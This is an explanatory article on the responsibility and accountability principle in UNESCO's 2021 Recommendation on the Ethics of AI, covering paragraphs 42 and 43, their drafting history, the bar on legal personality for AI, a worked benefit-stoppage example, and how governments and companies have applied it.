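# UNESCO's principle of responsibility and accountability for AI systems

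## What does the principle require, and of whom?

The member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an international standard, on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation contains ten principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Under one of them, "responsibility and accountability", a person or an organisation should always answer for a decision in which an AI system played a part, never the system itself. The principle takes up two of the document's 141 paragraphs, 42 and 43, and much of its meaning depends on other paragraphs.

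### UNESCO and its recommendations

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945, directs it to work for peace by getting countries to cooperate in those fields, and bars it from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. UNESCO has no power to inspect companies or fine governments.

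UNESCO's member states set standards through the General Conference, which meets every two years and gives each state one vote. The conference can adopt a convention, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, or a recommendation, which states do not ratify. A convention needs a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation needs a simple majority. UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) defines a recommendation as a text in which the conference sets out principles and norms and "invites" states to apply them, by legislation or otherwise, as their constitutions allow. If a draft convention falls short of a two-thirds majority, the conference may turn it into a draft recommendation.

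Adoption creates some procedural duties. Each state must submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session that adopted it, and the conference considers states' reports on what they have done. Applying the provisions is optional, since UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) recommends that states do so "on a voluntary basis". Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments* describes UNESCO's recommendations as non-binding, but holds that states have a political and moral obligation to implement them. That obligation has some weight here because 193 member states adopted the text by acclamation, according to a UNESCO brochure (2023). Paragraph 141 also leaves states' existing obligations under international law unchanged, so a government that uses an AI system in a way that violates a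 human-rights treaty is still in breach of that treaty.

The Recommendation begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make those values more concrete. Responsibility and accountability is the eighth, after human oversight and transparency. The Recommendation then lists what states should do in eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender and labour.

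### Paragraph 42: who answers

The principle applies to states and to "AI actors", which paragraph 2(b) defines as any person or organisation involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle. Its examples include researchers, programmers, businesses, universities and end-users. The life cycle runs from research and design through sale, financing, use and maintenance to the system's termination. An investor who pays for a system is therefore an AI actor, and so is a clerk who reads its output. A person the system assesses is probably not an AI actor unless they also use it.

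Under the first of paragraph 42's two sentences, AI actors and states should respect, protect and promote human rights, and promote the protection of the environment, while taking on "their respective ethical and legal responsibility". States' responsibility also extends to AI actors within their "effective territory and control", so a government answers for how it supervises the companies in its territory as well as for the systems it runs. Paragraph 4 likewise treats states both as AI actors and as the authorities that make the rules.

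The principle's second sentence covers anything that people decide or do "based in any way on" an AI system. Ethical responsibility and liability for it should "always ultimately be attributable" to AI actors, in a way "corresponding to their role" in the system's life cycle.

With the words "based in any way on", the sentence covers decisions that an AI system only informed as well as those it made. It applies when a bank manager refuses a loan after giving a little weight to an automated credit score, and also when a bank lets software refuse applicants with no manager involved.

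"Always" rules out exceptions for cheap or experimental systems, for highly autonomous ones, and for errors that nobody foresaw. It is the most ambitious word in the paragraph, and the one that philosophers who write about "responsibility gaps" (harms for which no human meets the usual conditions of responsibility) have most reason to dispute.

The word "ultimately" allows for automated steps without a human at each one, as long as the chain leads back to a person or an organisation. For example, one program may call another, which acts on a third program's forecast.

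Responsibility is "attributable" if someone could trace it to a particular person or organisation, even if nobody has yet done so. A country could therefore meet this standard even if nobody compensates the victims. Paragraph 55 covers investigation and compensation.

The phrase "corresponding to their role" limits each AI actor's responsibility to its own role. A programmer who wrote one component is not responsible for the whole system, and a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool does not take on the designer's responsibility. The Recommendation does not specify how much responsibility each role carries.

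UNESCO's Recommendation also doesn't define "responsibility" or "accountability". In ordinary use, a person is responsible for a decision or its outcome if others can properly attribute it to that person, morally or legally. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of harm, usually by paying compensation. These can fall on different parties. For example, a clerk may be responsible for a mistake, the minister accountable to parliament for it, and the ministry liable to pay compensation.

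The phrase "ethical responsibility and liability" is ambiguous, but it probably includes legal liability. If "ethical" modified both nouns, the sentence would concern only moral blame, which is hard to reconcile with the reference to "ethical and legal responsibility" in paragraph 35 and the request for states to provide liability rules in paragraph 68. Under paragraph 140, the Recommendation should also be understood as a whole.

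Both sentences use "should". Summaries sometimes replace it with a stronger word. For example, eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes e-commerce in developing countries, writes in its account of UNESCO's principles that there "must be clear accountability mechanisms". The difference matters because UNESCO's text does use "must" elsewhere, mostly for duties that international law already imposes, such as respect for human rights. The "should" in paragraph 42 makes attribution a recommendation.

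### Paragraph 43: the means of checking

Attributing responsibility depends on evidence, and paragraph 43 lists the arrangements that should produce it. The Recommendation does not define these arrangements either, but its policy areas describe what most of them involve.

- **Oversight** means that someone with authority watches how a system behaves and can step in. Paragraph 35 extends it beyond the individual at the controls to "inclusive public oversight", which would take in regulators and other public bodies.
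- **Impact assessment** is an inquiry into whom a system may harm or benefit, and how. Under paragraph 50 it should cover human rights, labour rights, the environment and the position of vulnerable people. UNESCO has its own questionnaire for the purpose, the Ethical Impact Assessment.
- **Audit** is an examination of a system, its data or its operators against a standard. Paragraph 53 calls for external review as part of the assessment procedure, so an organisation's good opinion of its own product would not suffice.
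- **Due diligence** is the continuing work by which an organisation looks for harms it may cause, prevents or reduces them, and accounts for what it did. The drafters took the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a model for it, and paragraph 51 asks it of companies as well as states.
- **Whistle-blower protection** shields insiders who report wrongdoing from dismissal or other retaliation. It matters because employees often know of a fault long before an auditor arrives.

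Of the five, whistle-blowers receive the least thorough treatment. The Recommendation mentions them only in paragraph 43 and does not specify whom they should report to, which reports deserve protection, or what a state should do to an employer who retaliates.

The paragraph also does not specify who should build these mechanisms, only that they "should be developed". The policy areas partly fill this gap. Governments should set the procedure for impact assessments (paragraph 53), states and businesses should monitor systems throughout their life cycle (paragraph 52), and states should encourage organisations to consider appointing an independent "AI Ethics Officer" to oversee the work (paragraph 58).

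Under the second sentence of paragraph 43, both technical and institutional design should provide "auditability and traceability". A system is auditable if an outsider can examine it and test it against a standard. It is traceable if someone can follow a particular outcome back through the data, software version and human choices that led to it. An organisation can have one without the other. If an agency opened its software to inspectors but kept no log of individual cases, the inspectors could measure the general error rate but might be unable to explain why a given person lost a payment. Another agency might log every case but not let outsiders see the logs.

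In its brochure, UNESCO reduces the principle to auditability, traceability and the mechanisms, and omits the sentence on attributing responsibility to AI actors. Yet the example beside this summary concerns that responsibility. An applicant refused a loan by an automated system has no clear route of appeal "if there is nobody who can take ultimate responsibility for the decision". Someone who read only the summary could take the principle for a list of compliance tasks and miss their purpose, which is to let an injured person find out who must answer for the harm.

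### The paragraphs that complete the principle

Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life cycle and in cases of remedy, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A legal entity is an organisation, such as a company or public authority, that can hold legal rights and duties. The word "existing" prevents a state from satisfying the principle by making AI systems a new kind of legal entity and assigning responsibility to them.

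Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on an AI system because it works well, and may cede control to it "in limited contexts", but the choice remains theirs and the system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The principle therefore does not require a human to make every decision, but an organisation that fully automates a process still answers for all of it. Paragraph 26 sets a stricter rule for decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death, and calls for "final human determination".

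According to paragraph 37, liability regimes need transparency to work, and a lack of it can prevent people from challenging a decision and so infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Under paragraph 38, anyone whose rights and freedoms are affected by a decision should be able to learn the reasons for it and make a case to a designated member of staff with the power to review and correct the outcome.

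Under paragraph 55, states should use strong enforcement to ensure that harms caused through AI systems are "investigated and redressed". To make this possible, paragraph 68 calls for states to introduce liability rules where necessary, or clarify how existing ones apply. In doing so, they should take into account that ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons" and that no AI system should receive legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties in law. Although this wording includes "must", it is only something legislators should consider. An injured person cannot sue under paragraph 68 or any other paragraph, and has to base the claim on national law.

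### An example: a stopped benefit

Suppose a welfare agency buys a system that compares claimants' earnings with an income limit of 1,500 a month. One claimant earns 900 every four weeks. Once a year two of her paydays fall in the same calendar month, so the system counts 1,800. It recommends stopping her benefit, a caseworker confirms, and the payment stops, although her rate of pay has not changed and the agency's rules entitle her to the money.

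At least four AI actors had a part in this.

| AI actor | What it could answer for | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Adding up pay by calendar month; testing only on people with monthly wages | Design documents, test results, version history |
| Vendor | Selling the system as fit for benefit decisions; staying silent about known faults; setting it up badly | Contract, manual, fault reports from other customers, configuration files |
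| Agency | Buying the system and relying on it; setting caseworkers' workload and training; providing a way to appeal | Impact assessment, purchase file, staffing targets, audit reports, letter to the claimant |
| Caseworker | Confirming the recommendation without checking it | Log of what the screen displayed, time spent on the case, power to override, any written reasons |

Under paragraph 62, states that acquire AI systems for sensitive uses, which explicitly include welfare, should provide monitoring by oversight authorities. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should assess beforehand whether AI is appropriate at all.

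The direction of the inquiry depends on the records. If the developer's tests revealed the payday error and the vendor left it out of the manual, attention shifts to the vendor. If the manual contained a clear warning and the agency ignored it, the agency has more to explain. The log of the caseworker's screen may matter most. A caseworker who saw both pay dates, had ten minutes and could override the recommendation has much more to answer for than one who saw only the word "ineligible" and had forty seconds. Without that log, the agency could easily blame its most junior employee, who would have no way to rebut the charge.

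Some of the claimant's trouble can end before anyone settles these questions. Under paragraph 38, she should be able to get the reasons for the decision and reach an official who can restore the payment. But if she fell behind on rent in the meantime and lost her home, restoring the payment will not compensate her for that loss, and somebody has to bear it.

The Recommendation does not specify how to divide a loss among the actors involved. "Corresponding to their role" could mean in proportion to each actor's control over the system, knowledge, contribution to the error, or earnings from the sale, and these measures would divide the same loss differently. The Recommendation also leaves open whether the claimant must prove fault, whether she may recover the full sum from the agency and leave it to pursue the vendor, and who loses if a necessary record no longer exists. Paragraph 68 leaves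 such matters to national legislatures. One country could make the agency pay for everything, another could require the claimant to prove each actor's share separately, and both could say they had followed paragraph 42.

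## How was it agreed, and why does it rule out legal personality for AI?

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation" and to submit it two years later. Member states therefore negotiated the principle knowing that they would never have to ratify it. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, describes the talks, including the objections that governments wanted on record.

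### From expert group to adoption

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and by 15 May had produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). UNESCO ran a consultation over the summer, which drew more than 800 online responses and about 1,000 participants in regional meetings and workshops. Together they made more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text, and in September governments received UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

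Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, sent written comments. UNESCO's staff worked these into the draft in early 2021, and negotiations opened online on 26 April. About 300 people took part, on behalf of 102 member states and 49 observers.

The first week covered only a small part of the text. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, got states to agree to discuss only amendments of substance and high importance, and moved most of the work into informal consultations. Over 12 days and more than 40 hours, delegates went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, an average of roughly eight minutes per amendment, though some paragraphs took hours. The consultations had no power to make decisions. The formal meeting reconvened from 21 to 25 June, approved most paragraphs one by one, and produced UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial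 Intelligence* (2021).

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation that November, so none of the 193 member states objected strongly enough to force a vote. Some may not have examined the text closely, since only a little over half had joined the negotiations.

The United States attended the talks as a non-member and had no say in the adoption. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in July 2023, according to Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*. On 22 July 2025 it announced that it would leave again, and Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) gives the formal exit date as 31 December 2026. The U.S. State Department (2025) objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine and its focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. UNESCO addresses the Recommendation to its member states, which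 will have included the United States, the country with authority over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for about three and a half years.

### What changed in the wording

The experts' first version already contained the main rule of paragraph 42, on attributing responsibility to AI actors. That rule stayed in through every revision, though the provisions around it changed considerably.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
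|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing responsibility to a person or organisation | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | Member states "should ensure" that it is always possible |
| Who takes on responsibility | AI actors | AI actors | AI actors and member states |
| Share of each AI actor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "corresponding to their role" |
| Means of checking | "Appropriate mechanisms" | Oversight, impact assessment, due diligence | The same, with audit and whistle-blower protection |
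| Harms | Harms to users: "investigated, punished, and redressed" | Harms to users: "investigated and redressed" | All harms: "investigated and redressed" |
| Liability rules | States should introduce or clarify them | The same | States should do so "where necessary" |
| Legal personality for AI systems | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The experts themselves made one of the largest changes, which broadened the definition of an AI actor. In UNESCO's May draft, an AI actor was someone with an "active role" in researching, designing, developing, deploying or using a system. The September definition covers anyone involved in at least one stage of the life cycle, and the experts added trade and financing to the stages. Investors can therefore no longer argue, as they could have under the May definition, that they are not AI actors because providing money is not an active role.

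Adding the word "ethical" before "responsibility and liability" in paragraph 42 also made it unclear whether the sentence covers legal liability. A government that wanted a narrow reading could point out that the May draft did not include the word.

Paragraph 43 became stronger at each stage. In May 2020 it called only for "appropriate mechanisms" and for designers to consider auditability and traceability. By September it named three mechanisms and called for designs that ensured both properties. Audits and protection for whistle-blowers were added between then and June 2021. Both help outsiders obtain evidence that an organisation might prefer to withhold.

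The final version of paragraph 35 replaced the September version's "must" with "should", but it also asks member states to make attribution possible, including in cases of remedy, where an injured person is seeking redress. The September version did not specify who had to do this, which made it hard to hold anyone to the requirement. In a voluntary text, these additions are probably worth more than the stronger verb.

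Adding "and Member States" to paragraph 42 also strengthened it, because it made governments responsible themselves, as well as having them set rules for others. The phrase "corresponding to their role" is harder to judge. It protects minor contributors from blame for a whole system, but it also gives every contributor a reason to argue that its share is small. That could hurt victims in countries where courts make them recover each contributor's share of the damages separately.

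The word "punished" was gone by September 2020, before governments had begun to negotiate, so their bargaining cannot explain its removal. The same revision made another part of the provision firmer. In May, states were to ensure that harms "can be" investigated, but in September they were to ensure that harms "are" investigated, through "strong enforcement mechanisms". By June 2021 the words "to users" had also been removed. The September wording might have excluded people harmed by systems they had never used, such as most benefit claimants whose payments stop because of a faulty system.

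Some provisions on evidence became weaker. The September draft required public authorities to open their ethical impact assessments to the public, and the June text added "where appropriate". The September draft also gave people a "right" to know when a decision rested on an algorithm. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates agreed to drop the word. In the June text, people "should be fully informed" instead. However, the June text also added the chance to put one's case to a member of staff who can correct the decision.

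Civil society also pressed for changes. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) objected that the draft required final human determination only in matters of life and death. GPD wanted the same safeguard wherever an AI system's decision would seriously affect someone's human rights, as in criminal sentencing. The June text partly meets this request by extending the safeguard to decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse. GPD also feared that undefined "ethical values" would let governments get around human-rights law. Several delegations shared this worry and insisted that human-rights law come first, with ethics as guidance. Paragraph 42 now ties responsibility "in particular" to states' human-rights obligations.

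Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought them unnecessary, since a recommendation is voluntary anyway, but accepted them. The phrase changed very little legally, but it proved unexpectedly useful to delegates who wanted to keep the language on the role of businesses strong. They argued that the text was non-binding and now expressly voluntary, so there was no need to weaken it much further. They only partly succeeded. The September draft asked states to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies and others, while the June text asks states to "engage" them so that they "play their respective roles".

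Between June and November the provisions on responsibility changed only in grammar and punctuation.

### The objections on record

Several governments accepted the text but asked the rapporteur to note their disagreement. These notes have no legal effect, because the text created no legal obligation for them to limit, but they indicate where a provision is least likely to be applied.

Russia and Iran objected to whistle-blower protection, arguing that the provision would be meaningless in their countries because their laws do not recognise whistle-blowers as a distinct category. Other delegations had kept it because some countries could treat whistle-blowers as a threat. The objection is weak, since a state could create the missing legal category.

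Russia also reserved its position on the Ethical Impact Assessment and the Readiness Assessment Methodology, UNESCO's tools for examining AI systems and countries' capacity to govern them. It wanted both available only "upon request", and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such a long section on monitoring was premature. Many states replied that developing such methods was ordinary work for UNESCO, and that paragraph 49 already promised help only to "interested" member states. This wording met much of Russia's concern, but it also lets uninterested governments avoid UNESCO's scrutiny.

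Singapore raised a narrower concern about paragraph 39, under which transparency may require organisations to share code or datasets when human rights are under serious threat. Singapore pointed out that the paragraph does not specify who should receive them, and that open-ended sharing could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The paragraph does not distinguish, for example, between sharing code with an auditor bound to secrecy and publishing it on a public website.

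In its comment on paragraph 68, Japan warned against ruling out discussion of legal personality for AI, because there was no international consensus and the matter might become relevant later.

### The bar on legal personality

A legislature can grant legal personality without deciding whether the recipient has a mind. A company has no feelings, but it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and a legislature could let an AI system do some or all of these things.

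In February 2017 the European Parliament, in a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics, asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission's expert group on liability rejected this in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), arguing that existing persons and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, and its new resolution on civil liability started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

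UNESCO's experts ruled out legal personality for AI from their first version. In May 2020 they also wrote that responsibility "should not be delegated to an AI system". In September they dropped this clause and specified that "ultimate" responsibility must lie with natural or legal persons. Organisations could therefore still hand tasks to a system, as paragraph 36 allows. UNESCO's rapporteur reported a strong consensus for keeping the bar on legal personality, to uphold human oversight.

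Most of the legal argument is about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Suppose a company with assets of 50 million runs an AI system that orders drugs for hospitals, and an error causes losses of 2 million. Ordinarily the victims would sue the company. If the law instead made the system a legal person and the only party liable, and it had only 10,000, the victims would share that 10,000 and the company would keep its profits.

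Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this case in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons, but thought this would encourage people to use the systems to avoid liability, and that victims would struggle to hold the systems to account. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up with its own legal personality to stabilise the price of tin. The council ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments, and in 1989 Britain's House of Lords held that those governments did not owe the council's debts.

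Soon after the May draft appeared, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Legal personality & AI systems*, objected to the ban on legal personality for AI. It accepted the concern about escaping liability, but pointed out that the clause would also seem to rule out a legal entity run entirely by an autonomous system, and that a company is already a kind of artificial agent.

The comparison is fair up to a point. Companies act through human directors, whom a court can disqualify or imprison, and in unusual cases courts make shareholders pay a company's debts. An AI system with legal personality might have neither directors nor shareholders. But the comparison also shows a weakness in paragraph 68, because the owner of a dangerous system can already get much the same protection from liability by placing it in an ordinary company with 10,000 in the bank.

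Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that under some US statutes a founder could set up a limited liability company, use its operating agreement to commit it to act on a program's outputs, and then withdraw, leaving it without members. Other lawyers dispute that such a company could last. If it could, paragraph 68 would not clearly forbid the arrangement, because the company, not the AI system, would have legal personality.

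The better argument for legal personality therefore assumes that the AI system has money or insurance to pay claims. In 1992 Lawrence Solum, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined an AI system serving as a trustee and suggested that insurance could cover its liability to the people whose money it managed. In the hospital example, a law could grant the system personality on condition that it carried insurance of 5 million. The victims would then recover their 2 million without working out whether the developer, the vendor or the operator was at fault.

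However, a legislature can get the same result by making the company buy the insurance, as many countries already do with car owners. This also works better for large losses. If the error cost 8 million, victims of an insured company could claim the remaining 3 million from the company itself, while victims of an insured AI "person" would be 3 million short. The Commission's expert group said in 2019 that assigning funds to an electronic person would in effect cap liability, and that claimants would then try to get past the cap to the people behind it. As long as there is an owner to insure, then, compensation depends mainly on insurance, and legal personality adds little.

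Legal personality could be more useful where nobody can find an AI agent's owner, for example if someone releases the agent anonymously and it earns money by itself. Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate and assign individually. One use they propose is creating an identifiable party that others can contract with and sanction. Maritime law has a precedent, since claimants in many countries can sue a ship itself and have a court sell it, even if its owner is abroad or unknown. But an ownerless agent has little reason to register or buy insurance, so the scheme would depend on banks and hosting companies refusing to deal with unregistered agents. A legislature could also let courts seize the agent's money without making the agent a legal person.

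Some US states have since barred legal personality for AI. Idaho denied it by statute in 2022, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise it. There is little reason to credit UNESCO, because both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural world, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about legal rights for rivers. Banning AI personhood also leaves open who should pay for harm. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, came closer to UNESCO's principle because it combined such a ban with provisions that make owners, users and in some cases developers responsible for the harm a system causes.

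## What have governments and companies done to apply it?

UNESCO has turned the principle into two sets of questions. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) covers a single AI system, and the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) covers a whole country. More than 70 countries have taken up the RAM, while the EIA is still mostly being piloted. The main reforms on liability, which matters most to an injured person, have come from legislators who were already working on the problem or acted for their own reasons.

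### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire in eleven sections, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. They should start it at the design stage, use it to choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it regularly after launch. Officials often don't know how a product works, so they can pass questions to the bidders. In UNESCO's example, an agency doesn't own the data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like. It would describe the project, decide whether AI is a proportionate choice and assign roles, and could send most of the other sections to suppliers. A vendor may therefore answer many of the questions about its own product.

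Three sections check whether anyone is answerable for the system. The first, on project governance, requires the team to name whoever has "ultimate decision-making authority" and whoever runs each major part of the project, including outside firms. It also calls for a map of the people and organisations involved. In the example of the stopped benefit, the map would show the developer, the vendor and the agency. It might omit the caseworker, who uses the system but doesn't help buy or build it.

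In the section on human oversight, the team must say whether it can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at every stage, to a person or an existing legal entity, a question drawn from paragraph 35. The team must also say who can override the system, whether people may come to rely on it too much, and whether the system's decisions receive "meaningful human oversight" before they take effect. The welfare agency could answer yes to the last question, because a caseworker confirms every decision. UNESCO doesn't ask how long caseworkers have for each case or how often they reject a recommendation, though these figures would help show whether the oversight is real.

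The section on transparency and accountability has more than 30 questions. Some are about audits, including who conducts them, whether the auditors have conflicts of interest, and whether a log records every decision the system makes. Others are about complaints, including who reviews them, how long this takes and whether people can appeal. Only one is about whistle-blower protection. UNESCO asks "How is liability attributed?" but doesn't explain what a good answer would be. It also asks for a protocol on liability for "malfeasance caused by the algorithm", an odd phrase given the principle, since malfeasance means wrongdoing.

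A bad answer has few automatic consequences. The team should first establish that the system is not for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out. It then lists possible harms and rates each one for gravity, extent, likelihood and how easy it would be to repair. For serious cases, it describes what would justify stopping the system and what would require investigation and redress. UNESCO does not define a total score or a threshold above which an agency must abandon a purchase.

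The ratings also depend heavily on the team's judgement. UNESCO separates "serious" from "critical" gravity largely by how long the harm lasts, so a team that expected a wrongly stopped benefit to cause temporary hardship could choose "serious", while one that thought about evictions could choose "critical". UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams", and these teams will often want their project to go ahead.

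The EIA is therefore likely to be most useful when its answers are shared outside the project team. An agency can write them into the contract so it can enforce them against the vendor. It can also publish the completed form so a claimant knows who reviews complaints and by when. UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish it but doesn't require them to.

### The pilots

UNESCO tested its Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) in Colombia, Peru and Paraguay with GobLab UAI, a public-innovation lab at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the results.

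In Bogotá, the mayor's office assessed Chatico, the city's chatbot for public services, which raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it governed the chatbot sufficiently. In Peru, five public bodies tried the EIA on systems for agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education, and found that the EIA needed to accommodate such different uses. In Paraguay, the private firm Excelsis applied it to a chatbot for company data and found gaps between the EIA and the country's regulations.

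Participants said that the EIA had prompted conversations about responsible AI that their organisations had not been having, and several called the experience transformative. These are their own impressions, and Apolitical notes that the published record does not detail what the institutions changed afterwards. The best-documented change is to the EIA itself, which UNESCO says it is revising in response to teams' requests for plainer language, an interactive online version and separate modules.

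Teams typically completed the EIA in one or two half-day sessions. If half a day is four hours, that leaves about 20 to 45 minutes per section. This may be enough time to notice that a team hasn't considered appeals, but probably not to check whether an audit log works. The pilots were also a fairly easy test, since none of the systems that Apolitical describes decides whether someone gets a benefit or a loan, or goes to prison. A project with European Commission funding is now piloting both the EIA and the RAM in 18 countries.

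### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), with help from a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society. The assessment produces a country report and a plan for what the government should do next. Participation is voluntary, and UNESCO does not aim to rank countries.

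The legal part of UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) covers much of paragraph 43. Countries should report whether a law or policy provides for monitoring, redress and remedy when AI systems cause harm, whether anyone has assessed how well it works, and whether regulators or courts can demand information about a system's inner workings. Other questions cover impact assessments, special approval before the government buys AI, and whether people can use freedom-of-information law to learn how public bodies use AI.

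None of the legal questions mentions liability or whistle-blowers, which is surprising given paragraph 68. A thorough consultant might discuss liability under "redress", but a country could answer every question without revealing who pays for harm or whether the victim must prove fault.

In November 2025, UNESCO (2025) told a United Nations panel on science and technology that over 70 countries were implementing the RAM, up from 58 in September 2024. This figure can include governments that have only just started the assessment. Outside funding probably explains much of the growth. UNESCO lists projects with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in 15 countries, from Japan in 24 and from the European Commission in 18, which makes 57 countries if none appears twice.

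Chile was one of the first countries to finish UNESCO's readiness assessment. UNESCO and a consultancy worked with its government for a year and consulted more than 300 people. UNESCO reports that Chile's ministries coordinated poorly on data, that the public sector had substantial gaps in its knowledge of how to govern technology, and that there was little information on how technologies affected children, women and sexual minorities. The last two findings matter for accountability because an agency that does not know whom its systems harm is unlikely to investigate or compensate anyone. In May 2024 Chile launched an updated AI policy and sent an AI bill to its Congress, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations.

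Other assessments found more basic obstacles. In South Africa, only 15% of people had basic computer skills, and 5% had advanced ones. UNESCO chose this example for a submission about science and innovation, so it may not be typical of what the country reports emphasise. But audits and oversight need people who can examine a system, so a country with few such people will struggle to apply paragraph 43, whatever its laws require.

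### National strategies and the Riyadh forum

Several governments have drawn on the Recommendation in their plans. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) names the national AI strategies of Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, all from 2025, and Mauritius's plan for digital transformation. Nigeria explicitly modelled its strategy on the Recommendation. These links are documented, but UNESCO is reporting on its own influence. A strategy also only sets out what a government intends to do, and would not help an injured person in court.

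The link to UNESCO's Recommendation is weaker in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 the head of the country's data and AI authority, Abdullah Alghamdi, said its 2022 AI ethics principles were in line with the Recommendation, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) notes that one of the seven principles is accountability and responsibility. But the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already included accountability in the AI principles it adopted in 2019, so the similarity doesn't prove that Saudi Arabia took the idea from UNESCO.

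Alghamdi was speaking in Riyadh at UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which drew about 1,200 participants. The forum produced a joint declaration by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics. The declaration calls for stronger international cooperation on ethical, safe and sustainable AI, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). This call does not commit other governments to change their laws. Alghamdi also pointed to a framework for managing AI risks and a set of AI ethics labels, both of which Saudi Arabia had launched in 2026. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), he argued that countries should follow common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures.

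The first Global Index on Responsible AI (2024), an independent comparison of 138 countries, has separate themes for responsibility and accountability and for access to remedy. Its evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, roughly the Recommendation's first two years. The index covers government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups, so a country can score well without evidence that people harmed by AI systems obtain compensation.

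### What companies report

In February 2024, eight companies and industry bodies, including Microsoft, Mastercard and Telefónica, signed an agreement with UNESCO to build the Recommendation's principles into their AI work. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, set up the AI Company Data Initiative with UNESCO to see what companies do more generally.

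A study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The two organisations gave more weight to sectors where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. They aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and let investors nominate some. A language model extracted answers from annual reports, policies and websites, but only where a document stated them explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the organisations thank only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so the results are based almost entirely on what companies say in public.

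| Part of the principle | What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It can trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Traceability | It has a formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| Oversight | Its board or a committee oversees AI | 40% |
| Oversight | It has a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Impact assessment | It conducts at least one type of assessment | 28% |
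| Impact assessment | It conducts an ethical impact assessment | 5% |
| Complaints | Employees can submit complaints about AI for review | 2.3% |

Many more companies report oversight by a board or committee than report the arrangements that body would need to find out what went wrong. More than four-fifths of the companies that claim they can trace impacts to someone responsible have no model register, even assuming that every company with a register makes this claim. They might rely on contracts or project files instead, but the study didn't test whether any company could trace a harmful decision.

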